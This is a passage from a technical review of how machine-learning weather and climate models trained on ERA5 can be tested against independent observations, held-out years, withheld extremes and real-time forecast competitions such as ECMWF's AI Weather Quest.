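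The advantage is probably small for a ten-year average. If DLESyM made only half its usual error during those 18 months, its average error over the decade would fall by 7.5 per cent. Like DLESyM, NeuralGCM and both ArchesWeather models captured the faster warming after 2014 fairly well, and they had no training data from those years. The monthly output of all the models is public, so anyone can remove the doubt by comparing them only from July 2016 onwards.

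## Which observations are independent of the training data

Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, propose quality standards for forecasts sent to farmers in low- and middle-income countries. They warn that observations from the training years can give "false reassurance" even if they played no part in the training, because they describe the same states of the atmosphere. For example, if a network trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014 has memorised the weather of July 1998, it will also do well against rain gauge records from that month.

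### How two data sets depend on each other

The optimism formula shows how much a second data set helps. Suppose ERA5 and another data set both give the mean temperature of one place in one year:

ERA5 value = m + v + a

second value = m + v + b

Here m is the part that the model's inputs determine, v is internal variability, and a and b are the errors of the two data sets. Assume that these errors have nothing to do with the weather. If the network's fitted value picks up a fraction w of the chance part of its target, v + a, its covariance with the second value is

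w × [Var(v) + Cov(a, b)]

The second data set is a clean test only if this covariance is zero.

Data sets that cover the same years record the same natural variations, even if their instruments differ. If annual mean temperatures vary by 0.5 K and ERA5's error is typically 0.1 K, the variances are 0.25 K² and 0.01 K². Testing a model on the data that trained it overstates its accuracy, and switching to a data set with unrelated errors would then leave 96 per cent of that overstatement in place. If ERA5's errors were as large as the natural variations, which is more plausible for local rainfall, switching would remove half of it.

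Errors a and b are related if both data sets use the same measurements. S-RIP, an international comparison of reanalyses, distinguishes "full input" systems from those that take in only surface data. ERA5, Japan's JRA-3Q and NASA's MERRA-2 all use data from balloons, aircraft and satellites, many of them the same ones, so a faulty instrument can bias all three in the same direction. Aircraft thermometers, for example, read about 0.2 K too warm at cruising altitude. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that this error affected ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim, once the number of aircraft reports rose around 1999. ERA5 estimates the error and corrects for it.

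Two products can also have related errors because they fill gaps in the observations with similar weather models, and the gaps were once very large. *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022* reports 17,000 observations a day in 1940, compared with 25 million by 2022, and describes the early southern hemisphere as "mainly statistical". ACE2-ERA5, whose training data start in 1940, therefore learned partly from ECMWF's weather model. Satellite data also involve modelling, because the instruments measure radiation, which has to be converted into temperature or rainfall.

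### What ERA5 leaves unused

Hersbach and colleagues report that ERA5's main analysis used 94.6 billion observations between 1979 and 2019. The table compares the observation types listed in their paper and in ECMWF's documentation with the long records that exist for each variable. The last column covers measurements that ERA5 did not use, though even these are not a fully independent test in the years a network was trained on.

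| Variable | Length of record | What ERA5 uses | What remains for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature over land | Thermometers since the 19th century | Land stations | Stations whose data ECMWF did not receive, and years before 1940 |
| Rainfall | Gauges since the 19th century, satellites since about 1979 | US radar and gauge estimates from 2009, and satellite signals affected by rain | Gauges outside the US, and US gauges before 2009 |
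| Humidity | Balloons since the 1940s, satellites since the late 1970s | Stations, balloons, some aircraft and many satellites | Little except balloon readings above about 16 km |
| Clouds and radiation | Satellites since about 1980, more accurately since 2000 | Satellite signals affected by cloud, but no measured energy flows | NASA's CERES measurements of reflected sunlight and emitted heat, since 2000 |
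| Upper-air winds | Balloons since the 1940s, satellites since about 1980 | Balloons, aircraft, ground-based radars and cloud movements tracked by satellite | Winds from the European laser satellite Aeolus, 2018 to 2023 |
| Wind near the ground | Stations for many decades | Nothing over land | Land stations |
| Ocean interior | Automatic floats worldwide since the early 2000s | Nothing | Float measurements, but an atmosphere model has no values to compare with them |

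Rainfall and radiation are easier to check independently than most variables, because their ERA5 values come from short forecasts, not the corrected analyses. A network trained on ERA5 rainfall learns the rain that ECMWF's 2016 weather model produced. Hersbach and colleagues compared ERA5's monthly rainfall with GPCP, a data set that combines satellites and gauges, and found an average correlation of 0.77, up from 0.67 for ERA-Interim. A network that copied ERA5's rainfall perfectly would get the same 0.77. ECMWF also warns that ERA5 contains "rain bombs", unrealistically heavy rain over small areas that appears a few times a year, mostly in the African highlands.

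Satellite rainfall data are less independent of ERA5 than rain gauge data are. ERA5 takes in signals from microwave instruments on the rain-measuring satellites TRMM and GPM, and satellite rainfall data sets use many of the same instruments. Some machine-learning models have also been trained on satellite rainfall data. In 2024, Yuval and colleagues described a version of NeuralGCM trained to predict satellite-based rainfall, so those observations are not an independent test of it.

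Subsurface ocean measurements, which ERA5 does not use, would test a learned model that simulates the ocean below the surface. Ocean reanalyses, however, are not fully independent of ERA5. Hersbach and colleagues note that ECMWF's ocean reanalysis, ORAS5, uses the same sea surface temperature records as ERA5.

### Errors in the training data

A second source of information, such as a forecast, can expose errors in the training data even when it covers the same years. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, started six-hour GraphCast forecasts from ERA5 four times a day from 2014 to 2016, years that were in GraphCast's training data. On about 7 per cent of dates at 06 UTC, ERA5 was several degrees warmer than the forecast over an area of Ethiopia about 1,000 km across.

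The evidence suggested that the error was in ERA5 rather than GraphCast. ERA5's temperature jumped from one day to the next, but GraphCast's did not, and neither did the temperature in ECMWF's own short physics-based forecasts. On the same dates, ERA5 showed no matching jump in the temperature of the ground or of the air higher up.

The cause was the timing of a few weather reports. Some Ethiopian stations often miss the report due at 06 UTC, 9 am local time, and send one at noon instead. ERA5's surface analysis accepts readings up to three hours from the target time, so it treats the noon temperature as a morning one. It rejects readings more than 7.5 °C from its own forecast, which usually catches the error. On days when the morning warms less than usual, the noon reading passes this check, and there are few other stations nearby to correct it.

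The weighted average used in reanalysis shows how large the jump can be. ERA5 assumes a typical error of 1.5 K for the forecast and 2 K for the station, which gives the station reading a weight of 0.36. One reading that is 7 K too warm would raise the analysis at that spot by 2.5 K, and four such readings close together would raise it by 4.8 K. ECMWF's daily analyses use the same method and contain the same error, so comparing them with ERA5 would not have revealed it.

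Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast learned little of the error. On dates without the error, its 06 UTC forecasts for the region were 0.14 K too warm, a warmer bias than in 98.8 per cent of land areas of the same size, although cold biases this large are fairly common. But GraphCast may have learned a good part of the error as a constant warm bias. Training minimises squared error, so a network that could not predict when the error would occur would do best by forecasting slightly too warm every day. For an error of about 3 K on 7 per cent of dates, the best constant bias is about 0.2 K.

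The error also affects climate trends because its frequency changes over time. It affected 8.0 per cent of 06 UTC values in 1980, 0.5 per cent in 2000 and 7.2 per cent in 2014 to 2016. If each case adds about 3 K, the region's average temperature at that hour contains a false cooling of about 0.2 K followed by a false warming of the same size. ERA5's uncertainty estimate gives little indication of the error. At Addis Ababa, on the 10 per cent of dates with the largest discrepancies, the typical discrepancy was 3.0 K and the estimated uncertainty was 0.51 K, compared with about 0.45 K on other dates.

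Two other reanalyses, JRA-3Q and MERRA-2, which Baxter and colleagues compared with ERA5, also cast doubt on the drying that ERA5 shows in the lower tropical atmosphere. In ERA5, the air about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans became drier from the start of the 1980s, then moistened by a similar amount from the late 1990s. Earlier work that Baxter and colleagues cite places the doubtful part before about 1993. Most of the AIMIP networks trained on the full period, but they showed little change in humidity or a slight increase.

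The disagreement does not show which product is right. Physics-based models simulate steady moistening throughout, but Baxter and colleagues think the models may moisten too much, because they also warm the upper tropical atmosphere almost twice as much as ERA5 does. It is safest not to count ERA5's humidity trend for or against a network until other evidence settles the matter.

Tropical cyclone records are a clearer case of independent observations. Meteorologists compile the track and strength of each storm in the IBTrACS archive. ERA5 uses central pressures from this kind of record for the years before 1979 but not afterwards. Beucler and colleagues used the archive to check forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023 by Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GenCast. The forecast tracks were broadly realistic for the first few days, but the networks represented the storm's strength poorly. Beucler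 and colleagues note that this is consistent with ERA5's known errors in cyclone strength, which a test against ERA5 would have hidden.

### Stations and satellites outside ERA5

The cleanest way to obtain independent station data would be to withhold some stations from the reanalysis itself, but doing so now would mean rerunning it. Hersbach and colleagues say that ECMWF typically completed six to nine days of ERA5 per day of computing, so repeating 1979 to 2014 as a single run would take four to six years. ECMWF shortened the original production by running several periods at once.

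ERA5 excludes some readings by design, such as wind measured 10 metres above land, so these are available without a rerun. This makes the Norwegian test by Chen and colleagues more independent than it first appears, since the station winds they used should not have entered ERA5, although air pressure from the same stations may have. The networks were also not trained on the later years of the test, so for those years both the measurements and the weather were new to them. Chen and colleagues found that FourCastNet 3, GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based forecast all substantially underestimated winds above 10.8 metres per second.

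Researchers can use this test on any network that predicts wind near the ground, but as the Norwegian comparison showed, the wind at a single station can differ a lot from the wind in a coarse grid cell. For a climate simulation, they would have to compare averages or the frequency of strong winds. Over decades, a new instrument or trees growing near a station can change those statistics even if the climate does not change.

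Readings that ERA5 rejected are a poor substitute for withheld stations. ERA5 rejected many of them because they disagreed with its forecast, so they include a high proportion of faulty readings and unusual local weather. Hersbach and colleagues use a better method to evaluate ERA5 itself. They compare balloon readings with the short forecast that ERA5 makes before it assimilates those readings. The forecast does not use the readings it is compared with, but earlier balloon readings from the same site have already influenced it.

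CERES measures how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it emits. ACE2-ERA5 predicts both, and its test decade of 2001 to 2010 lies within the CERES record, so a comparison over those years would test it on weather withheld from training and against measurements not used in training. NeuralGCM predicts neither. CERES tracks changes well, but its absolute values are less certain. NASA adjusts the long-term average difference between incoming and outgoing energy to agree with the heat that floats measure in the ocean, so CERES and the floats are not independent checks of a simulation's long-term average.

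Aeolus measured winds through much of the atmosphere, and its whole record falls within AIMIP's test decade. All the AIMIP networks that provide upper-air winds could be compared with it. Single readings have random errors of several metres per second, which averaging reduces. The record covers less than five years, which is too short to determine trends well.

### Land warming without land thermometers

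The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), takes in only surface pressure, though its weather model also receives observed sea surface temperature and sea ice. Pressure differences determine most of the wind, so pressure readings show whether the air over a region came from somewhere warm or cold. The model can then estimate air temperature without thermometer readings from land. The version that Hersbach and colleagues describe covers 1871 to 2010.

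Its developers used this to check the thermometer record, which critics had questioned because stations move, cities grow around them and instruments change. In *Independent confirmation of global land warming without the use of station temperatures*, Compo, Sardeshmukh and colleagues (2013) compared the reanalysis with the thermometer record from 1901 to 2010 and found that they largely agreed. According to Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Calculations Provide Independent Confirmation of Global Land Warming Since 1901* (2013), the reanalysis captured more than 80 per cent of the observed variation. It differed from the thermometers in the US Midwest, Argentina and eastern Brazil. Berkeley Lab lists possible causes, including faults in the pressure data, changes in land use, problems with the thermometers and the conditions set in the calculation.

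Compo and colleagues' comparison was independent of land thermometers but not of ocean temperatures, and a warmer ocean warms the land in almost any atmosphere model. Baxter and colleagues report simulations in which physics-based models received observed sea surface temperatures while carbon dioxide and other outside influences stayed at pre-industrial levels. The land still warmed by 0.60 K between 1981 and 2014, compared with 0.90 K when those influences changed as observed. Much of the agreement in the comparison could therefore come from the sea surface temperatures. The comparison is still good evidence that faulty land stations did not create the warming, because a model that used none of their temperature readings warmed too.

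For learned climate models, the most useful part of this reanalysis is the period before 1940, which ERA5 does not cover. Modellers could run any AIMIP network that accepts monthly SST and sea ice with the values for 1901 to 1939, then compare the simulated land temperatures with the reanalysis or with thermometer readings. ACE2-ERA5 would also need carbon dioxide levels of about 296 to 311 parts per million, which are at or below the lowest in its training data. The comparison would be less useful for ACE2-ERA5 between 1940 and 1978, because it was trained on those years.

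The early reanalysis has larger errors than ERA5, especially in the southern hemisphere, where there were few barometers. Sea surface temperature measurements were also sparse, and an error in them would affect the network and the reanalysis in the same way. A second reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA-20C, covers 1900 to 2010 using only surface pressure and winds over the sea. Comparing the two reanalyses gives some idea of the uncertainty, but they share many pressure readings. The early 20th century was also cooler than the training period, so success there would not show that a network can simulate a warmer climate.

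### The last ice age

Evidence from the distant past is the most independent of ERA5, because the two share no instruments or weather. About 21,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the air contained around 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide and the globe was roughly 4 to 7 K colder than before industrialisation. Scientists estimate temperatures from pollen, ice cores and the chemistry of plankton shells. Modellers have tested physics-based models on this period for decades, because its climate change was several times larger than that of the past century.

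The range of 4 to 7 K shows how uncertain the evidence is. Pollen responds to rainfall and carbon dioxide as well as temperature, and plankton may record one season rather than the whole year. Some global maps of ice-age temperature use a physics-based model to fill the gaps in this evidence. Testing a network against such a map would partly test whether the network agrees with that model, so individual sites are a more independent test.

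Networks trained on ERA5 are poorly suited to this test. Ice sheets up to several kilometres thick covered much of North America and northern Europe, but the height of the land never changed in the training data, so a network could not learn the effects of such a change. The AIMIP networks have no input for carbon dioxide, and ACE2-ERA5 was not trained on any value close to 190 ppm. NeuralGCM could represent part of the ice sheets' effect, because its equations for large-scale flow include the shape of the land, but its neural network would still be operating far outside its training data.

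A narrower test is possible for networks driven by sea surface temperature (SST). A modeller could supply reconstructed ice-age SST and sea ice and compare the simulated cooling with evidence from tropical land, far from the ice sheets. If the network failed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its response to the ocean, the missing carbon dioxide or errors in the reconstructed SST.

### Training directly on observations

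Some newer networks learn from observations without using a reanalysis. ECMWF introduced one, GraphDOP, in 2024 and reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. *DAWP* (2025) explains that raw observations are difficult to use because their positions are irregular. GraphDOP handles this irregularity with a graph neural network, which can link points at any distance from one another.

Training directly on observations avoids some errors of the reanalysis. The faulty timing in Ethiopia, for example, arose when ERA5 combined the reports with a forecast for a different hour, and a network that received each report with its correct time should not learn that error. Developers can also leave out a set of stations or a whole satellite before training, which with ERA5 would require a new reanalysis. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a Google weather model that its developers train on weather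 stations and a satellite-radar rainfall product, then test at locations left out of training.

A withheld station is not fully independent if its neighbours were in the training data for the same days. In the Bangladesh rainfall study, models given only the date and station appeared skilful for this reason. Testing a network at new locations shows whether it can estimate values between stations, but testing it on new weather also requires years outside the training data.

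Training on observations also leaves fewer of them for testing. Station winds and rain gauges are valuable for checking ERA5-trained networks because ERA5 left most of them out. Once developers train on them, they can no longer use those years of measurements as a separate check. Many satellite instruments work for only five to twenty years, so reserving one for testing can mean excluding most of the data of its kind from training.

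Beucler and colleagues point out that even systems that forecast directly from observations keep some link with physics-based models, because they rely on observational products that contain physical modelling. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), from Microsoft, reports that the global forecasts from such systems are still significantly worse than the physics-based forecasts that weather centres issue. Christensen and colleagues note that a network that forecasts only at station locations would leave many people without a forecast in places with few stations.

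Training directly on observations does little to relieve the shortage of independent data for testing climate simulations. GraphDOP and similar systems forecast days ahead, and none is among the AIMIP models. If developers extended them to decades, the systems would still have only the same few decades of satellite data and the same single warming trend to learn from. Direct training would make testing easier only if developers set aside some instruments and the test years in advance, and kept both out of the training data for later versions of the model.

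## Holding out years and extreme events

Developers who train on ERA5 can still withhold some of its years for testing. The network is then tested on weather that was not in its training data, although the data used to score it still contain ERA5's errors. The difficulty of the test depends on which years they withhold, because the climate has warmed for most of the record.

### Where the test years lie

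| Withheld years | Example | Climate compared with the training years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block inside the record | ACE2-ERA5, 2001 to 2010 | Within their range | The model can interpolate between cooler and warmer years |
| The latest years | AIMIP, 2015 to 2024 | Slightly warmer | The period is short, and developers soon know the results |
| The earliest years | 1940 to 1978, for a model trained from 1979 | Cooler | Observations are sparse |

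Baxter and colleagues call ACE2-ERA5's test decade "out-of-sample" but "in-distribution", meaning that the model was not trained on those years but was trained on similar conditions. Carbon dioxide rose from about 371 to 389 parts per million in that decade, and the training data contain both lower and higher values. A network could therefore get the decade's average temperature right by interpolating between the climates of 1995 and 2011. Withholding such a decade can still expose memorising. For example, cBottle-1.3 failed to reproduce the stratospheric wind cycle after 2014, and it would probably have failed in a withheld decade in the middle of the record too.

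Testing on the latest years is closer to how people want to use these models, but it requires only mild extrapolation. If land kept warming at its 1981 to 2014 rate, the average land temperature for 2015 to 2024 would be about 0.65 K above the 1979 to 2014 average, and many individual days would still resemble days in the training data.

The earliest years test whether a network can extrapolate to a colder climate. Landsberg and Barnes describe a 2024 experiment in which Rackow and colleagues ran three weather networks (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS) in the climates of 1955, 2023 and 2049. All three had been trained on data from 1979 onwards. They were generally too warm in the 1955 climate, slightly too cold in the 2023 climate and much too cold in the 2049 climate. A network biased towards the average climate of its training data would make these errors. A test on the 1950s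 can therefore give some indication of how a network will behave in a warmer climate, for which no observations exist.

AIMIP's rules excluded the years before 1979 from the training data, so modellers could use 1940 to 1978 as a second test period, almost four times as long as the official one. But ERA5 had few observations in its early years, so a mismatch between a model and ERA5 could come from errors in ERA5. These decades were also cooler, so they contain fewer of the hot extremes that matter most in a warming climate.

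### AIMIP's results for 2015 to 2024

Most AIMIP networks had larger errors in their average climate in the test decade than in the training period, and most were too cold. Henn and colleagues report that the differences among each network's five runs were usually small compared with these errors. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and both ArchesWeather models reproduced the warming fairly well.

ACE2.1-ERA5, MD-1.5 and cBottle-1.3 were 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold over land. A forecast that repeated the training average would have been about 0.65 K too cold if land had kept warming at its earlier rate, and colder still if the warming had sped up. The three networks may therefore have done no better than that forecast.

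MD-1.5's developers validated on the cool years at the start of the training period and ACE2.1-ERA5's developers on the warm years at the end, so the choice of validation years does not explain which networks failed.

Larger errors in the test decade do not prove overfitting, because shorter averages vary more by chance. At a place where annual means vary by about 1 K, the typical chance error of a perfect model is 0.24 K for a 36-year average and 0.45 K for a ten-year one. But chance errors should be warm in some places and cold in others, so they cannot explain why most of the networks were too cold overall.

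A physics-based run through the same decade would show how much of the increase to expect, but GFDL-CM4's stops too early.

### How much the observed ocean gives away

In physics-based models, observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice alone account for about two thirds of the recent land warming, and every AIMIP network received both for the test decade. Reproducing the warming after 2014 therefore shows that a network can simulate how land warms in response to a warmer ocean, but not that it could have predicted the ocean warming.

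A simple baseline would show how much the SST gives away. For each place on land, a modeller could fit a straight line between annual temperature and global average SST over 1979 to 2014, and then use the SST of 2015 to 2024 to predict the test decade:

predicted temperature = training average + b × (SST − training average of SST)

The slope b is fitted only to the training years. Over 1981 to 2014, land in ERA5 warmed 2.78 times as fast as the ocean. With that value for b, the baseline would predict land 0.83 K warmer than its training average when the ocean is 0.3 K warmer than its training average. The baseline has two fitted numbers per place and does not simulate weather. If a network predicted the warming no better than this baseline, simulating the atmosphere would not have improved its prediction of average land temperature. The network could still be better at predicting rainfall,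 winds or extremes. Adding tropical Pacific temperature as a second input would make the baseline harder to beat in El Niño years.

The line's slope also includes the direct effect of carbon dioxide, which rose together with SST. The test decade doesn't reveal this fault, because the line will keep predicting well as long as the two rise together, as will a network that has learned the same shortcut.

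### Temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier

Landsberg and Barnes measured the cold bias in recent winter forecasts in years, by finding the ERA5 period whose land temperatures best matched the forecasts. Temperatures forecast by FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather resembled those from 15 to 20 years earlier overall, and from 20 to 25 years earlier over the eastern United States.

They also tried a persistence forecast, which assumes that the temperature in nine days will be the same as today's. This is a poor forecast for any particular day, but its average over a whole winter was almost exactly right. A 90-day winter shifted by nine days shares about 90 per cent of its days with the original, so the two averages could hardly differ much. The two networks also started from recent weather, yet they drifted away from the present climate within days.

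Pangu-Weather, like FourCastNet, underestimated ERA5 temperatures most in warm conditions. The warmest tenth of its nine-day forecasts were 0.34 K too cold, and the coldest tenth were 0.12 K too warm.

Smoothing, along with the shortage of warm days in the training data, could explain part of this pattern. Beucler and colleagues note that networks trained to minimise squared error tend to produce smoother forecasts, because a sharp feature in the wrong place counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred. Smoothing makes the warmest forecasts too cool and the coldest too mild. If FourCastNet's forecasts were all shifted 0.45 K too cold, its average error at nine days, and smoothing added 0.45 K of error at each end, the warmest forecasts would be 0.90 K too cold and the coldest about right, almost exactly as observed. Smoothing might therefore explain why the cold error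 is concentrated in warm weather, but it would not explain the overall shift.

ACE2-ERA5 had the opposite pattern in its long simulation, with larger errors in the coldest temperatures. In the eastern United States, its winters resembled those of about 30 years earlier. The bias was largest over North America, Europe and Russia, and was smaller in summer than in winter. This pattern matches the warming since 1940, with the largest errors where the climate has changed most. Warming has been faster in winter than in summer, and in many northern regions faster for the coldest days than for the warmest.

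This result also shows that a held-out block inside the record is not always an easy test. ACE2-ERA5 only had to interpolate between cooler and warmer years, but its output was still too cold.

### How little ten years can settle

Ten annual values contain less information than ten separate measurements if a warm year tends to follow a warm year. Suppose that each year's departure from normal has a correlation of r with the previous year's, and that this link fades in proportion over longer gaps. The variance of an average over n years is then approximately

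(s²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

where s² is the variance of a single year. Independent years would give the same variance if there were only

effective number of years = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the correlation between successive years is r = 0.5, ten years count as 3.3 independent years under the approximation for long records, or 3.8 under the exact sum. The 36 training years count as about 12.

For a prescribed-ocean run, r should be calculated from the differences between the simulation and ERA5, because SST already accounts for some of the persistence in the raw temperatures. The next table shows the typical error if a single year's random variation is 0.1 K.

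| Quantity | 36 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average, r = 0 | 0.02 K | 0.03 K |
| Average, r = 0.5 | 0.03 K | 0.05 K |
| Trend per decade, r = 0 | 0.02 K | 0.11 K |
| Trend per decade, r = 0.5 | 0.03 K | 0.15 K |

Ten years are enough to detect a large error in the average. A cold bias of 0.85 K is many times larger than 0.05 K, so chance does not explain the failures of the three coldest AIMIP networks.

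Trends are much harder to test. Land warmed by about 0.28 K per decade between 1981 and 2014. With r = 0.5, random variation could easily change a ten-year trend by 0.30 K, twice the typical error, so a decade without warming would be consistent with an unchanged long-term rate. Henn and colleagues found that most networks got the sign of most trends right in the training period, but trends in the test period were noisier. Running a network more times reduces the noise in its trend, but not the noise in ERA5's.

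The test decade also contains few independent samples of the response to El Niño. Henn and colleagues measured this response by comparing each variable with Niño3.4, an index of sea surface temperature in the central tropical Pacific. The decade has 120 monthly values of the index, but they change slowly. If the correlation from one month to the next is 0.9, they count as about six independent values. The decade contained two strong El Niños, in 2015–16 and 2023–24, and a weaker one in between.

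The training period is 3.6 times as long as the test decade, so an estimate of the El Niño response from the test decade should be about 1.9 times (the square root of 3.6) as uncertain. The networks' errors in this response were larger in the test decade, by a similar margin for most of them. Henn and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the shortness of the test period. A real loss of skill would probably have affected some networks more than others, as it did for warming.

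Modellers could test on more of the same record by rotating the withheld block. They would train one network without the 1980s, another without the 1990s and so on, and score each on the decade left out of its training. This would provide four or five test decades but require four or five times as much training computation. The test decades would include more El Niños than a single block, but they would all come from the same historical record, with one warming trend.

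### Withholding extremes

Developers can also withhold a kind of event, such as the strongest storms, to test whether a network trained on weaker storms can predict stronger ones. Splitting the data by date does not test this reliably, because a heatwave or cyclone in the held-out years may closely resemble one in the training years.

Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 with and without tropical cyclones of category 3 to 5, the three highest wind-strength categories. They then tested each version on category 5 storms from later years. All versions forecast global weather about equally well overall, but the version trained without these storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately.

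Other versions of the network were trained without strong storms from just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They retained some skill for category 5 storms in that region, so the network could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The strength of the storms in the training data seems to have mattered more than their location. Withholding a single famous storm while leaving similar ones in the training data is therefore a much easier test.

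The experiment shows that a good overall score can hide a complete failure on rare events, because they contribute almost nothing to a global average. It does not show that every learned climate model would fail in the same way, since it tested only forecasts of a few days by one family of networks, and ERA5 underestimates the intensity of strong cyclones.

Record-breaking weather is a natural version of this test, because a new record lies outside everything previously observed at that place. Landsberg and Barnes cite two 2025 studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Kent and colleagues, in which AI models did worse than traditional models on such events. Zhang and colleagues compared networks including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based forecast for record heat, cold and wind. The networks had larger errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and they tended to forecast temperatures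 that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold.

Choosing cases by their outcome makes part of this error unavoidable. Suppose a forecast always gives the correct average of what could happen, and has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. On days that turn out to be three standard deviations hotter than normal, the average forecast will be 0.9² × 3, or about 2.4, standard deviations above normal. Even this correct forecast falls short because some of the heat was unpredictable. Training a network on squared error pushes its forecasts toward this kind of average. A single physics-based forecast keeps more of the natural variability, so it looks better on days chosen for being extreme.

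A fairer comparison would also count false alarms, or score probabilities over all days. Smoothing cannot easily explain Sun and colleagues' result, however, because they compared versions of the same network trained on different sets of storms.

### Forecasts issued before the outcome

The AI Weather Quest, a competition that ECMWF started in August 2025, tests forecasts of weather that has not happened yet, so no model can have trained on it. Every week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. At this range, the details of today's weather have little effect, and forecasts depend more on slower influences such as the ocean.

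The teams forecast probabilities. For each place, the organisers divide the range of past weather into five equally likely parts, called quintiles, and a team gives the chance that the coming week will fall into each. The score compares the running total of these probabilities with the outcome:

RPS = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (P₅ − O₅)²

RPSS = 1 − (RPS of the forecast / RPS of the reference)

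Pₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in quintile k or a lower one. Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes one of ECMWF's own entries, explains that the reference forecast gives each quintile a 20 per cent chance. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose a team gives the five temperature quintiles, from coldest to hottest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. If the week falls in the hottest quintile, the forecast's RPS is 0.765 and the reference's is 1.2, so the RPSS is 0.36. If it falls in the coldest quintile, the RPSS is −0.47, so the penalty for leaning the wrong way is larger than the reward for leaning the right way.

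A warming climate can make this score easier to earn. If warming has changed the odds to the percentages in this example, a forecaster who repeated them every week without looking at the weather would score about 0.08 over time. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), which presents a network for the same forecast range, removes the linear temperature trend from both forecasts and observations before setting the quintile boundaries, so that the trend does not count as skill in its evaluation.

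*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first two seasons, autumn 2025 and the following winter. Forty-two teams took part. Five models beat the reference at both forecast ranges in autumn, and seven did in winter. MicroDuet led both seasons and significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based forecast for every variable at both ranges. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), which describes the method, reports that the system also beat the physics-based forecasts of five other agencies in autumn.

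But MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The best system that did not take physics-based forecasts as input, ECMWF's AIFShera, improved significantly on ECMWF's forecast mainly for rainfall. These results are strong evidence that machine learning can correct a physics-based forecast, but weaker evidence that it can replace one at this range.

The leaders changed in spring 2026. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as that season's top scorers. A season has only 13 weekly forecasts, and if the scores of neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, these are equivalent to about four independent forecasts. Part of any change in the leaders may therefore be due to chance.

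The number of successful models also rose over the year, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that much of the increase came from new entrants. Among models that took part in at least 80 per cent of the weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable, so the rise may not mean that developers were learning from their results. Scores were particularly high during heatwaves outside the tropics and during the El Niño or La Niña event then under way, so a model's score also depends on which weeks it was tested on.

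The competition's rules also make it harder to skip difficult weeks, because a team appears in the season's ranking only if it has submitted forecasts up to the chosen week. But each team may enter up to three models, and the best-scoring one will look somewhat better than it is. The weather is new to every model, but the reference data come from ERA5T, the early release of ERA5, so they still contain ERA5's systematic errors.

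ECMWF planned to score each region separately in the second year and to add forecasts of the number of tropical storm days and of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves around the tropics over one to two months. The storm forecasts should provide more evidence about rare events, though any one season will contain few of the strongest storms.

### Why decades are different

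A weekly competition produces 52 results a year, but a ten-year climate prediction issued today would not produce its first result until 2036. By then, its developers would probably have replaced the model several times. Even ten years of observations would leave the trend uncertain. A test as long as AIMIP's training period would last until the 2060s.

Short forecasts can still expose errors that matter for climate. The developers of CliMA, a hybrid climate model, entered the Weather Quest and found faults in how the model handled the stratosphere, sea ice and atmospheric waves. Some of these faults appeared within a week. According to Beucler and colleagues, the developers kept many of the resulting changes in later versions that also simulate the ocean. But a forecast for next month cannot test a model's response to another 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because the concentration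 barely changes in that time.

A partial solution is to freeze a climate model now and test it as new years arrive. AIMIP expects groups to publish their trained networks, and Henn and colleagues list public code archives for each one. Anyone could run the 2026 versions with the observed SST of 2027, then 2028, and so on, adding one value to the record each year. Developers could not have chosen the designs of these versions to suit those years, though they may choose the designs of the next generation to suit 2015 to 2024. The runs would not be true forecasts, because they would use observed SST.

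Someone has to keep the frozen versions and apply the same tests to all of them. Ullrich and colleagues propose that a trusted independent organisation check and collate results from both learned and physics-based models. They want every model to be tested the same way, and they want to stop developers from reporting only the measures on which their model does well. They also want groups to share their code, trained networks and data.

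They recognise that developers may aim for a high score on a fixed set of tests instead of a better model. They would therefore require every group to report all the measures, because they argue that improving all of them at once is nearly impossible without making the model more realistic. That argument is weaker for tests on historical data. A sufficiently flexible network trained on the whole record could do well on many measures by reproducing the record, so the evaluator would also have to control which years the developers used.

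Neither existing project is fully independent in this sense. ECMWF runs the Weather Quest, competes in it and calculates the scores internally, although it publishes the evaluation scripts. Brian Henn ran the AIMIP comparison and also trained one of the entries, ACE2.1-ERA5. There is no sign that this favoured the model, which was among the worst at reproducing the warming. Baxter and colleagues, who had not entered a model, also used the published output to do their own evaluation.

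An outside evaluator could also record how many versions each group tried and accept only models submitted before a fixed date. It could not hide past years from developers, because ERA5 is public. For decades-long simulations, it would mainly help by preserving today's models unchanged until there are enough new years to test them.

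## Changing the ocean temperature or carbon dioxide and checking the response

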